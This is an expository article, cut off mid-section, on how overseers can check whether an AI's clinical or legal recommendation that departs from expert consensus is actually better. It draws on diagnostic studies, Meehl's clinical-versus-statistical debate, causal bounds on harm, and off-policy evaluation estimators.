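# Verifying AI recommendations that diverge from expert consensus

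## When an AI and the experts disagree about a case

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now advise on decisions that experts used to make unaided, such as how to diagnose a patient or whether to admit them to hospital. Some of that advice differs from what the experts would do, on the premise that the system's assessment of the particular case is more accurate than theirs. Verifying such advice means finding out whether following it leads to a better result than following the experts.

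A patient arrived at a Boston hospital with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that has travelled to the lungs. The patient improved at first and then grew worse, and the medical team suspected that the medication was not working. An AI model working from the medical records correctly attributed the decline to a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) recounts the case. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) ran o1, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, on the records of past emergency patients, so its answers played no part in anyone's care.

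A doctor on the ward would have had to decide without the hindsight that makes this case seem to favour listening to the AI. Across 76 emergency cases, o1's list of up to five diagnoses at triage, the first assessment on arrival, included the right one or something very close 67.1% of the time. Two experienced physicians working from the same information managed 55.3% and 50.0%. The model did better than both but still missed in about a third of patients, and its wrong lists look much like its right ones.

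The overseer is the person or body that must decide whether to follow a recommendation, in this case the treating doctor and elsewhere perhaps a hospital or a court. In a disagreement case, the AI recommends something other than what the experts would choose. If following the AI gives the better result, the disagreement is a correct divergence. If the AI is wrong but reports high confidence, the disagreement is a confident error. The overseer may be unable to tell which it is when the advice arrives, and wrongly following or rejecting the advice is harmful. Some of the harm may fall on the overseer. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reported research finding that such doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

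Disagreements between colleagues are easier to handle than disagreements with an AI. The systematic review *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* points out that two equally experienced physicians can explain their reasoning to each other and perhaps find each other's errors. It is unclear, however, how much weight an algorithm's suggestion should carry. Language models can now give reasons when asked, but a fluent explanation can accompany a wrong answer. *The Deception of Certainty* describes a worst case in which the machine's result contradicts established methods and nobody can validate it. The article links this to the novice/two-expert problem in social epistemology, in which someone without the relevant expertise has to choose between two apparent experts. It leaves open how often doctors will face this situation.

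### What lies behind a disagreement

Some advice diverges because the system weighs the patient's data differently from the experts, and it would change if the data changed. We can call this a deliberate divergence, without assuming that the system has intentions. Other divergent advice comes from a slip, such as a misread dose or an invented item in the patient's history. If the Boston patient's records had contained no sign of lupus, the same diagnosis would have been a slip. The overseer can often catch a slip by checking the record, but a deliberate divergence may be wrong even if it is consistent with the record.

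An AI and the experts may disagree for four reasons, which call for different remedies. The first is that they have different information. In the Boston study the model saw only text, while a doctor at the bedside also hears how distressed a patient is and looks at the scans. The AI could have more information when a file is too long for anyone to read, although Adam Rodman, who co-wrote the study, told Michigan Public that the AI would probably have done less well on the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. In either case, the remedy is to give each side the facts it lacks and see whether they still disagree.

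A disagreement between an AI and an expert may well persist when both have the same facts, because they can draw different inferences from them. The two physicians in the Boston comparison received the same data as o1, so missing information cannot explain why the lists differed. This kind of disagreement is the hardest for an overseer to resolve, because there is no further document to fetch. A disagreement is simpler when one side believes something false about the case, and that side can just as easily be the human.

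The remaining source of disagreement is a difference in goals. *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, by Pozzi and Jongsma, imagines a 68-year-old whose symptoms could mean a severe heart condition or a less urgent stomach complaint. The physician suspects the stomach and recommends outpatient follow-up, while the AI reports a high probability of a cardiac event and advises immediate admission. In this example the two disagree about the facts, but they could give opposite advice even if they agreed on them. Suppose both put the chance of a cardiac event at 10%. Someone who considers a missed event 20 times as bad as a needless admission should admit the patient if the chance exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%, while someone who considers it five times as bad should admit only above 1 in 6, or about 17%. At 10%, they would give opposite advice without either making an error.

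When two people make the same prediction but still disagree about a case, accuracy cannot settle the matter, because it only compares predictions with outcomes. The same problem arises in choosing treatments. According to *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence*, most algorithms recommend whatever best extends life expectancy, while a patient may prefer the treatment that minimises pain. More survival data would not resolve that difference. Pozzi and Jongsma go further and question the general habit of resolving disagreements by asking which party has the better knowledge. They are right when the disagreement is about goals, but when the two sides give different probabilities of a heart attack, somebody still needs to find out whose estimate is more accurate.

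### Why overall accuracy does not settle a disagreement

An obvious way to decide which side to believe is to compare how often each is right. Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer, the AI is right 90% of the time and the experts 85%, and their errors are independent, meaning that an error by one side doesn't change the chance of an error by the other. In 1,000 cases, the experts make 150 errors, and the AI is right in 135 of those cases. The AI makes 100 errors, and the experts are right in 85 of those. The two sides therefore disagree in 220 cases, or 22%, and the AI is right in 135 of them, or 61%.

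That is much weaker support for the AI than "right 90% of the time", and with more accurate experts, a disagreement can even be a reason to doubt the AI. If the experts are right 95% of the time, they err in 50 of 1,000 cases, and the AI gets 45 of those right. The AI errs in 100 cases, 95 of which the experts get right. The AI is therefore right in 45 of 140 disagreements, or 32%. Its overall accuracy is still 90%, but an overseer who follows it whenever it disagrees with the experts will be wrong in about two-thirds of those cases.

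The AI's errors are probably not independent of the experts' errors. Both sides may find the same cases hard, and a system that has learned from experts' past decisions may have learned their mistakes. On a yes-or-no question, the AI and the experts agree whenever both are wrong, so they disagree only when exactly one side is right. If *a* is the AI's error rate, *e* is the experts' error rate and *c* is the share of cases in which both err, then the AI alone is right in *e* − *c* of all cases and the experts alone are right in *a* − *c*. The AI is therefore right in (*e* − *c*) / (*a* + *e* − 2*c*) of the disagreements.

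| AI accuracy | Expert accuracy | Both wrong | They disagree | AI right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 1.5% (independent) | 22% | 61% |
| 90% | 85% | 8% | 9% | 78% |
| 90% | 95% | 0.5% (independent) | 14% | 32% |
| 90% | 95% | 4% | 7% | 14% |

When the AI and the experts share errors, they disagree less often, and the side that is more accurate overall is even more likely to be right when they do. Their agreement is also weaker evidence that they are right. When they agree, both are wrong in about 2% of cases in the first row, where errors are independent, and in nearly 9% in the second row. An overseer who examines only the disagreements will miss all of these errors.

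Measured agreement between an AI and experts can be misleading. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, covers a set of 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians chose the AI's top-ranked diagnosis 60.9% of the time. The clinicians had already seen the AI's output, so some of that agreement may be due to its influence.

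When an AI and clinicians disagree, the AI is sometimes right in a large majority of cases. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports 1,300 assessments of ear images in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's and then gave a final one. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 assessments, or 38%. They switched to the AI's answer in 395 of these, and it was correct in 379, so the AI was right in at least 76% of the disagreements. Only 76 of the 499 involved professors of otology. The rest involved residents, who are doctors still in training, so the result is weak evidence about disagreements with the best available experts.

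Even if we know how often an AI is right when it disagrees with experts, that figure is an average over very different cases. An AI that is right in 61% of disagreements may be right in nearly all of one kind and hardly any of another. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment in which people judged from a photograph whether someone was over 21 and then received an AI's answer. It concludes that an overall accuracy rate may not be enough. People may also need to know how informative the AI is in cases like the one before them, and how far its answer depends on the same information as their own.

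### The older debate, with the roles reversed

Psychologists argued over a version of this problem long before modern AI, but in their version it was the human who claimed to know the individual case. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether clinicians or simple statistical rules better predict outcomes such as whether a released prisoner will reoffend. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells the argument and its evidence. The earliest study Meehl found was by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who in 1928 scored Illinois prisoners 0 or 1 on each of 21 factors and added up the points. This rule was right for 86% of the men it marked as unlikely to violate parole, compared with 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. It was right for 51% of those it marked as likely violators, compared with 30% and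 51% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the rule had to classify everyone.

Later comparisons had similar results. A 2000 meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues covered 136 predictions. Mechanical methods were better by roughly five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the two approaches were within about five points of each other in 48%, and clinicians were substantially better in fewer than 6%. A second meta-analysis, from 2006, covered 48 predictions. Statistical methods did better in 52% of them, the two approaches were comparable in 38%, and clinicians did better in 10%.

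The clinicians' best reply was that an actuarial table gives only averages. The psychologist Gordon Allport objected in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent doesn't have an 80% chance of reoffending, because he either will or won't for reasons in his own life. Meehl took the objection seriously and gave its most famous illustration. In his example, an actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg would be right to overrule the table and put the chance near zero.

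Meehl accepted that clinicians might be good at spotting broken-leg exceptions, but he denied that they could vouch for this themselves. When a clinician says a case is different, the overseer should check how often clinicians have been right when they said so. If they were right less often than the table in those cases, the overseer should ignore the claim.

Recht argues that this scoring method nearly guarantees the result. Suppose that a fraction *q* of the people with the same recorded data go on to reoffend, and that the penalty for a forecast is its squared distance from the outcome. Forecasting a probability *p* for everyone in the group then gives an average penalty of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*, the group's own rate. A clinician who has only the same data can match that forecast but cannot improve on it. The argument does not cover the broken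 leg, because that fact is not in the recorded data.

The AI is now in the clinician's position, because it is in effect claiming that this case is an exception to what experts normally do. Meehl's reply to clinicians applies here too, which means counting the AI's successes only in cases where it and the experts disagree, and leaving out the many easy ones where everybody agrees. His result doesn't show that the AI is right more often just because it is statistical. It concerned questions with a short list of possible answers, where both sides had the same data. Recht adds that statistical rules lose accuracy quickly as populations change. A good record from a few years ago may describe a different set of patients.

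### Predicting and choosing

Successes can be counted only if the correct answer eventually becomes known, as it often does for a diagnosis. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the Boston study, describes how two physicians independently read each patient's entire record, including follow-up visits, and settled on a final diagnosis. The lupus answer could be checked this way because the patient either had lupus or did not, whatever the doctors did next. Many forecasts can be checked just as clearly once enough time has passed.

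Advice about what to do is harder to check. Suppose the hospital admits the 68-year-old on the AI's advice and no heart attack follows. The AI may have overestimated the danger, or the admission may have prevented the heart attack. Had the patient gone home and stayed well, that would not show how admission would have turned out. No records contain the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened to the same patient under the action not taken. Parole decisions can be only partly checked, because a board can learn how the men it released behaved but not how the men it kept in prison would have behaved outside.

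A good diagnostic record therefore only partly supports an AI's advice about treatment. Brodeur and colleagues caution that emergency decisions often depend more on triage, immediate management and where the patient should go next than on diagnostic accuracy. They did test management on five written cases, where o1-preview, an early version of the model, had a median score of 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using conventional resources. But the scoring rubrics came from a panel of 25 physician experts, so the scores measure how closely an answer matched the panel's view of good management and don't measure whether patients recovered.

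A single case shows only the outcome of the action taken, so researchers compare average outcomes over many cases. They treat the AI's advice as a decision rule, which maps the facts of a case to an action. They then try to estimate the rule's value, meaning the average outcome if everyone in a population were treated according to the rule.

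## What it means to know the individual case better

Suppose an AI advises admitting the 68-year-old whom the physician would send home. Whether the advice is good depends on what statisticians call potential outcomes. Y(1) is the outcome if the hospital admits the patient and Y(0) is the outcome if it doesn't, each scored 1 if the patient is alive a month later and 0 otherwise. The individual effect of admission is Y(1) − Y(0), which is 1 if admission saves the patient's life, 0 if it makes no difference, and −1 if the patient dies because of it, for instance from an infection caught on the ward.

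An AI that knows the case better than the physician should be better at telling which of these applies. But only one of the two outcomes can be observed for any patient, so the AI has to learn from other people who resemble the patient in their recorded features, X, such as age, symptoms and test results. It can estimate only the average effect among people with the same features, written E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

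In the same notation, the value of a decision rule π is V(π) = E[Y(π(X))], where π(X) is the action the rule picks for someone with features X. Among rules that use only X, the best one treats every group whose average effect is positive and no group whose average effect is negative. *Estimating heterogeneous treatment effects versus building individualized treatment rules* (Chen and Xie, 2022) explains that such a rule needs only the sign of the effect, so more accurate estimates of the effect may not improve the advice. An AI that estimates a drug's benefit at 2 percentage points when it is really 10 still correctly recommends the drug.

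### Only the disagreements count

Call the AI's rule A and the experts' rule E. If both pick the same action for a patient, the outcome is the same whichever rule the hospital follows, so that patient adds nothing to the difference in value. This leaves

V(A) − V(E) = P(A and E disagree) × E[Y(A) − Y(E) | A and E disagree],

where Y(A) and Y(E) are the outcomes under the actions that each rule picks.

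*Selecting and Ranking Individualized Treatment Rules with Unmeasured Confounding* (Zhang, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) applies this identity to a malaria programme in West Africa. One rule treats the youngest 20% of people, who are under 7, and another treats the youngest 40%, who are under 20. The difference in value between the two rules is the average effect on people aged 7 to 19, multiplied by their share of the population. Both rules treat toddlers, so results for toddlers don't affect which rule is better.

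An AI could match the experts in 95% of cases without providing any evidence about whether it is right in the other 5%. Even a large advantage in those cases would look small in the overall figures. If following the AI saves 10 more lives per 100 disagreements, overall survival rises by only half a percentage point. The average over all disagreements can also be misleading, because an AI may do well when it adds a treatment the experts would omit and badly when it withholds one they would give. An overseer should look at these two kinds of disagreement separately.

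Records are also least complete for the cases where the AI and the expert disagree. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either released people on a signature or required cash bail. In 943 hearings, the judge did not see the recommendation of a risk-scoring formula. The judge and the formula differed in 284 (30%) of these hearings, and the formula was harsher in 195. In all 284, the records show what happened after the judge's decision, but not what would have happened under the formula's. The researchers could therefore only give a range for how the formula compared with the judge, but it was narrow enough to show that the formula alone would have made more errors about who would miss a court date or commit a new violent crime if released.

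### What a perfect trial leaves unknown

Suppose experts would withhold a drug from a group of patients and the AI recommends it. Researchers run a randomised trial on these patients, large enough to rule out chance, and find that 60% survive with the drug and 50% without it. The drug raises survival by 10 percentage points, so the AI is right about the group. But each patient was in only one arm of the trial, so the result does not show how many patients the drug helped and how many it harmed.

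Let *h* be the share of patients the drug harms, meaning those who would survive only without it. The 50% who survive untreated are these patients and those who would survive either way, so 50% − *h* would survive either way. The 40% who die on the drug are the harmed patients and those who would die either way, so 40% − *h* would die either way. The drug saves the remaining 10% + *h*. No share can be negative, so *h* can be anything from 0% to 40%, and the share saved can be anything from 10% to 50%.

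| Type of patient | No one harmed | Outcomes independent | As many harmed as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives either way | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Saved by the drug | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Killed by the drug | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Dies either way | 40% | 20% | 0% |

All three columns of percentages produce the same trial result, so researchers could not tell them apart by running a larger trial. In the middle column, knowing how a patient would do without the drug does not help predict how they would do with it.

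Econometrics has an established method, associated especially with Charles Manski, of reporting a range when the data cannot determine a single number. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) gives the general formula for the share of patients helped. If *p*₁ is the survival rate with treatment and *p*₀ the rate without it, the share lies between max(0, *p*₁ − *p*₀) and min(*p*₁, 1 − *p*₀). If the drug can never harm anyone, the range shrinks to a single number, here 10%. That assumption has to come from knowledge of how the drug works, because the trial result fits the alternatives just as well.

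Knowing more about the patients can narrow the range. Suppose half of the patients in the trial are young, with survival of 90% on the drug and 50% off it, and half are old, with survival of 30% on it and 50% off it. The overall rates are still 60% and 50%. But the share harmed must now be 0% to 10% of the young and 20% to 50% of the old, or 10% to 30% overall. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) proves that this procedure gives the narrowest range the data allow, and applies it to job counselling in France. Moving unemployed people from private to public counselling slightly raised the average chance of finding work within six months. After accounting for their recorded features, Kallus found that the lowest possible share harmed was above zero, so the move must have left some people worse off, though the data could not show which ones.

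The share of patients harmed, *h*, also limits how much knowing the individual case could help. A doctor who knew both potential outcomes of every patient in the trial would give the drug to everyone except those it kills, and survival would be 60% + *h*. Depending on *h*, perfect knowledge could therefore raise survival to as much as 100% or not raise it at all. If the drug harms nobody, even an AI with perfect knowledge cannot save more lives than a doctor who treats the whole group. *Can the potential benefit of individualizing treatment be assessed* (2022) derives such limits from published trial summaries, and they apply to any real treatment rule, since none can do better than a perfect one.

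### Whether the hidden harm should matter

Statisticians disagree about whether an overseer should care how many people a treatment harms if it is better on average. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, argue that the average is enough. In their example, 49% of a group recover with treatment and 21% without it, so treatment could prevent anywhere from 0% to 21% of patients from recovering. They would treat everyone in the group regardless, because any other rule based on the same information would lead to fewer recoveries. They call the counterfactual approach of Judea Pearl and colleagues, which assesses treatments by their separate probabilities of benefit and harm, "dangerously misguided". Sarvet and Stensrud, in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023), add that when the outcome is death, the rule selected by the counterfactual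 approach will generally lead to more deaths.

The case for the other side starts from the medical principle of doing no harm. Many people think it worse to kill a patient with a drug than to fail to save one by withholding it. Suppose an overseer gives one death caused by the drug as much weight as two lives saved. In the trial above, the drug is worth giving only if 10% + *h* is greater than 2*h*, that is, if *h* is below 10%. The trial's results are consistent with any *h* up to 40%, so this overseer cannot decide from the trial alone whether to give the drug.

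Critics have objected that such preferences are irrational. In a version of Russian roulette devised by Gelman and Mikhaeil, someone who weighs harms unequally prefers a one-in-six chance of death to a one-in-seven chance. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that a preference with the same numbers can make sense in a courtroom. Suppose five-sixths of arrestees would avoid rearrest if released and six-sevenths would under cash bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of people and causes one for 12%, and a judge might reasonably give more weight to the harm done by the state. They prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if they are defined over both potential outcomes and not only the one that occurs. This answers the charge of incoherence, but an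 overseer who weighs harm more heavily than benefit usually still needs to know how many people a decision would harm and how many it would help, which no ordinary trial can reveal. The averages from a trial are enough only for an overseer who weighs the two equally.

### People like this one

Even the average effect depends on which people the AI averages over. Everyone belongs to many groups with different rates, and philosophers call the choice between them the reference class problem. Tian and Pearl imagine a Mr B who has survived a disease without taking a certain drug and wonders whether to start. Among people who chose to take it, 0.2% died. In an experiment that assigned the drug at random, 1.6% of those given it died. Neither figure is Mr B's risk, because neither study examined his group, the people who survived without the drug. Combining the two studies shows only that his risk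 is between 0.2% and 3.1%.

Each feature the AI adds makes the comparison group more like the patient but also smaller, so the estimated treatment effect becomes less precise. Ten yes-or-no features divide 10,000 trial patients into 1,024 groups of about ten. If survival rates in the trial's two arms are near 60% and 50%, the standard error of the estimated effect (its typical error due to chance) is about 1 percentage point in the whole trial and about 30 points in a group of ten. With enough features, the group contains only the patient, so there are no other patients from whom to estimate the effect.

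Statistical models predict how a patient will respond to treatment by assuming that patients who are similar in some respects will respond similarly, and different models assume different things. In *Do machine learning methods lead to similar individualized treatment rules?*, Bouvier, Peyrot and colleagues (2023) applied 22 methods to a trial of aspirin in 19,435 stroke patients. The resulting rules recommended aspirin for anywhere from 11% to 90% of patients. One rule that treated 11% and another that treated 90% must have given opposite advice for at least 78% of patients. Yet the estimated share of patients alive and independent after six months was 40.0% under the first rule and 39.9% under the second, compared with 39.6% if everyone received aspirin. The researchers found no significant evidence that aspirin's effect varied with the recorded features, although any one of these rules,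 seen alone, would have looked like personal advice.

Models also disagree about individuals outside medicine. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes two models that scored the same applicants to a selective college and placed 73% of them in different tenths of the ranking. An overseer can therefore learn something about divergent advice by checking whether a second model gives the same advice. If it doesn't, the original advice depends at least as much on the choice of model as on the person being assessed.

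The features also limit which patients the AI can tell apart. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) sorts patients into seven groups whose members an algorithm cannot distinguish. For each group, a hospital can admit everyone, discharge everyone or leave the decision to the physician, who may know something that separates the members. One such policy admits everyone in the highest-risk group and defers to the physician about the rest. Within a group, the AI can give only a probability, so Allport's objection to actuarial tables applies to it as well. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, give the example of an 87% probability of pneumonia, which does not settle whether a particular patient has it.

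### How much people differ in their response

Better features will not help an AI much if people respond to a treatment in much the same way. Stephen Senn has argued for two decades that medicine overestimates how much their responses differ. In *Individual response to treatment* (2004), Senn imagines 1,000 patients who each try a treatment once, with success in 700 cases. This is commonly read to mean that the treatment always works for 70% of people and never for the rest, but the result would be the same if it worked 70% of the time for everyone. In that case, there would be no distinct group of responders for an AI to find.

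Cut-offs can create apparent responders too. Senn (2019) discusses a review of 23 paracetamol studies in which 59% of patients had at most a mild headache two hours after taking the drug, compared with 49% on placebo. The review concluded that 10% of patients benefited. In *Dont hold your breath* (2017), Senn reproduces both percentages with simulated data in which paracetamol shortens every headache by about a quarter. Everyone in the simulation benefits. The 10% are the people whose headaches would have lasted between 2 hours and about 2 hours 39 minutes, which the drug shortens to under two hours.

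In a trial that Senn describes in *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine* (2018), 71 patients took two different doses of a drug. According to an extract in Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2018), 20 responded to both doses, 29 to neither, 14 only to the higher dose and 8 only to the lower. If response were a fixed trait, those last eight results would be very strange, since a higher dose should work for anyone who responds to a lower one. Senn attributes them to the same person responding on some occasions and not on others.

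Other data suggest the same conclusion but do not prove it. *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?* reviewed published trials and found that in most of them treatment barely changed the spread of patients' outcomes, or reduced it. A drug that helped some people greatly and others not at all might be expected to widen the spread, though not necessarily if the sickest patients gained the most. In fertility treatment, *How much variation in oocyte yield after controlled ovarian stimulation* estimates that the number of eggs collected could reasonably differ 3.4-fold between two similar patients treated alike, and 2.7-fold between two rounds of the same treatment in one patient. Most of the variation between similar patients would therefore remain even if the AI knew everything permanent about them.

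Some treatments clearly affect people differently. *Time to reality check the promises of machine learning-powered precision medicine* questions the field's larger promises but acknowledges the field's successes where the source of variation is easy to identify, as in diseases with a dominant genetic component. Bouvier and colleagues found a more encouraging result in a second trial, of tranexamic acid for head injuries. The two methods that did best mostly recommended the drug for patients with moderate coma scores and reactive pupils, which matched the trial's own findings.

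Personalized advice can also be right when a treatment has the same proportional effect on everyone. Suppose a drug cuts every patient's risk of death by a fifth, but its side effects kill 1 in 100. It prevents 8 deaths per 100 patients whose risk is 40%, but only 0.4 per 100 patients whose risk is 2%, so on balance it helps the first group and harms the second. An AI that estimates this risk better than the experts could correctly disagree with them without knowing anything about who responds to the drug. Senn's argument is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt an AI that claims a patient is unusually responsive than one that claims a patient is unusually sick.

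### What evidence about the advice can establish

A study may show that the AI's rule is better on average than the experts' rule. That advantage must come from cases where the two disagree, but it could come from only one kind of disagreement. The AI may be doing harm in another kind that is too rare to affect the average much.

Evidence from cases where the AI and experts disagreed is closer to what an overseer needs, especially if those cases resemble the present one. The trial with survival rates of 60% and 50% is such evidence, and it would justify following the AI for that group if the aim is to save as many lives as possible.

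It would not show that the AI is right about this person, who could be among the up to 40% whom the drug would kill. An N-of-1 trial gives one patient both treatments in alternating periods, and for a stable, chronic condition it can come close to showing whether the AI is right. When a decision can be made only once, such as whether to admit someone with a possible heart attack tonight, no trial can show what the other choice would have done for that patient.

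## Judging an untried recommendation from past records

To check whether its AI gives good advice, a hospital can start with the records of patients it has already treated. Doctors vary in how they treat similar patients, so some past patients received what the AI would have recommended, even if most did not. Researchers can use those patients' outcomes to estimate how all the patients would have done under the AI's advice. They call this off-policy evaluation because it uses records from one policy (the doctors') to evaluate another (the AI's).

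For each of *n* past cases, researchers need the facts available at the time, Xᵢ, the action the doctors took, Aᵢ, and the outcome, Yᵢ. They run the AI on each Xᵢ to get its recommendation, π(Xᵢ). If the recommendation matches what the doctors did, the record contains the outcome of following the AI; otherwise, the researchers have to estimate that outcome from other patients. This gives them an estimate of V(π), the value of the AI's rule.

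Suppose the AI recommends drug B for 200 past patients whose records look alike. Doctors gave 196 of them the usual drug, and 98 survived. The other four received drug B, and three survived. Survival was 75% on drug B and 50% on the usual drug, but one more death among the four would have made the rates equal.

### Four estimates from the same records

One way to fill the gap is to predict the missing outcomes. Researchers fit a model, Q̂(x, a), that predicts the average outcome for people with features x who receive action a. They then average its predictions for the actions the AI recommends:

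V̂ = (1/n) Σ Q̂(Xᵢ, π(Xᵢ)).

This outcome-model estimate has low variance, meaning it would change little if chance had produced a slightly different set of records, because the model learns from everyone who received drug B, including people unlike the 200. Relying on those people can also bias the estimate. If doctors mostly gave B to younger patients, the model predicts older patients' outcomes from those of younger ones, and these extrapolations look the same as its well-supported predictions.

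Importance sampling uses only the patients who happened to receive what the AI recommends. It gives more weight to those whose treatment was unusual, since each of them has to represent many similar patients who received something else. Let μ(a | x) be the probability that doctors took action a for someone with features x. The weight wᵢ is 1/μ(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) if the doctors' action matches the AI's and 0 if it does not, and the estimate is

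V̂ = (1/n) Σ wᵢYᵢ.

If doctors give drug B to 2% of such patients, and three of the four who received it in a sample of 200 survived, importance sampling gives each of the four a weight of 50 and estimates a survival rate of 3 × 50 / 200, or 75%. The method is unbiased when the probabilities are correct, meaning that it is right on average over many samples, but its variance can be very large. If doctors had by chance given B to six of the 200 and five had survived, the estimate would have been 5 × 50 / 200, or 125%.

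Weighted importance sampling prevents this by dividing by the total weight instead of the number of patients:

V̂ = Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The result is an average of real outcomes, so it cannot exceed 100%. Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018) report in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* that this estimator is biased in small samples, although the bias disappears as the number of records grows. Its variance is lower but often still too high.

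The doubly robust estimator starts with the model's predictions and uses the weighted patients to correct them:

V̂ = (1/n) Σ [Q̂(Xᵢ, π(Xᵢ)) + wᵢ(Yᵢ − Q̂(Xᵢ, Aᵢ))].

The difference Yᵢ − Q̂(Xᵢ, Aᵢ) is the model's error for a patient whose outcome is known. If the model is right, these errors average zero whatever the weights are. If the model is wrong but the weights are right, the weighted errors correct the model's bias. The estimator is called doubly robust because it needs only one of the two to be right. If both are wrong, it is biased too. Its variance is usually lower than that of importance sampling, because the weights multiply only the model's errors rather than whole outcomes.

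Suppose an outcome model fitted to other records predicts that 70% of these patients would survive on drug B, and the true probability that doctors give them B is 2%.

| Estimator | Four received B, three survived | Six received B, five survived |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome model | 70% | 70% |
| Importance sampling | 75% | 125% |
| Weighted importance sampling | 75% | 83% |
| Doubly robust | 75% | 90% |

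Adding just two patients makes the estimates range from 70% to 125%. The outcome model's estimate is the same in both columns only because it does not use their data.

### What the records have to contain

These estimates are trustworthy only if the records meet three standard conditions, which Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025) set out in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*. Consistency means that the recorded outcome is the one the patient would have had under the action taken, however that action came to be chosen. Overlap means that doctors had some chance of taking each action with every kind of patient. Unconfoundedness means that the recorded features include everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome.

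The last condition is the hardest to believe when the AI disagrees with experts. Doctors gave drug B to only four of 200 similar-looking patients, and they presumably had a reason. Perhaps those four looked stronger than their charts suggested, or the usual drug had already failed them. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, point out that the distortion can go either way. A drug looks worse than it is if doctors give it to sicker patients, and it looks good for everyone if they give it only to patients it suits. When a treatment is rare, the patients who received it are more likely to differ from the rest in some way that nobody recorded.

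Hormone replacement therapy is the best-known example of past records misleading people about a treatment. In an observational study, women on the therapy had 40–50% less coronary heart disease. Kallus and Zhou recount that a parallel randomised trial had to stop its hormone arm early because heart disease was dangerously more common among the women in it. More detailed records make such errors less likely, but no analysis of the records can show that nothing is missing, because they never include what would have happened to the same patients under a different treatment.

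The records can also lose information after doctors write it down. An AI may read a patient's full notes while the evaluators get a table with a few coded columns. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) prove in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* that if such a table merges two kinds of case, the ratio of the new rule's probability of taking each action to the doctors' probability must be the same in both. Otherwise the records do not determine the rule's value, and more records of the same sort would not help. This matters for an AI whose supposed advantage is that it notices details of the individual case, because a simplified table is likely to omit those details.

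Evaluators also need to know how likely doctors were to take each action, and in medicine they usually have to estimate this. If they put the probability of drug B at 4% when it is really 2%, importance sampling halves the weights and estimates survival at 37.5%. In a simulated navigation task with 15 steps, Raghu and colleagues found that average errors of only 0.06 in the estimated probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, could shift the estimated value of a rule by more than 50%. They then compared models of doctors' choices using real records of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A neural network's probabilities differed from those seen among similar patients by 0.21 for the mildest cases and 0.43 for the most severe. A simpler method that averaged over similar patients reduced these differences to 0.13 and 0.20. Both methods were less accurate for very sick patients, who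 are rarer and for whom a wrong recommendation could do the most damage.

### How many patients the estimate rests on

Even if the records meet every condition, there may be too few relevant patients. Researchers measure this with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would carry as much information as the weighted ones do:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The four patients on drug B have equal weights of 50, so the effective sample size is 200² / 10,000, or 4. If one patient had a weight of 500 and the others 50, the effective sample size would be only 1.6, because that patient's outcome would determine most of the result.

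For a rule that always picks a single action, the effective sample size among similar patients is roughly their number multiplied by the probability that doctors took that action. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) makes the same point about weights, which become extreme where past decision makers rarely took the recommended action, making the effective sample size very small. The AI's most surprising advice therefore has the least evidence. With four patients on drug B and 75% survival, the standard error is about 22 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 would take about 75 patients on the drug, or about 3,750 similar patients if doctors gave it to 4 in every 200, as they did originally. If doctors had been divided about the drug and given it to 80 of the 200, the existing records would be enough.

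If no doctor ever gave drug B to such a patient, importance sampling has no records to reweight. The outcome model still produces an estimate, but it is based entirely on data from other kinds of patients.

Researchers often cap extreme weights or exclude patients for whom the recommended action was very rare. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) observes that truncation changes the question to one about people with enough overlap. It can also produce confidence intervals that miss the true value too often. In the example, excluding everyone whose chance of receiving drug B was below 5% would remove all 200 patients. The estimate would be much more stable, but it would no longer cover the cases of disagreement.

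### Long sequences of decisions

In intensive care, doctors adjust treatment every few hours and may not learn the outcome for weeks. Each record then shows the result of a whole sequence of decisions, and importance sampling multiplies the weights from every step:

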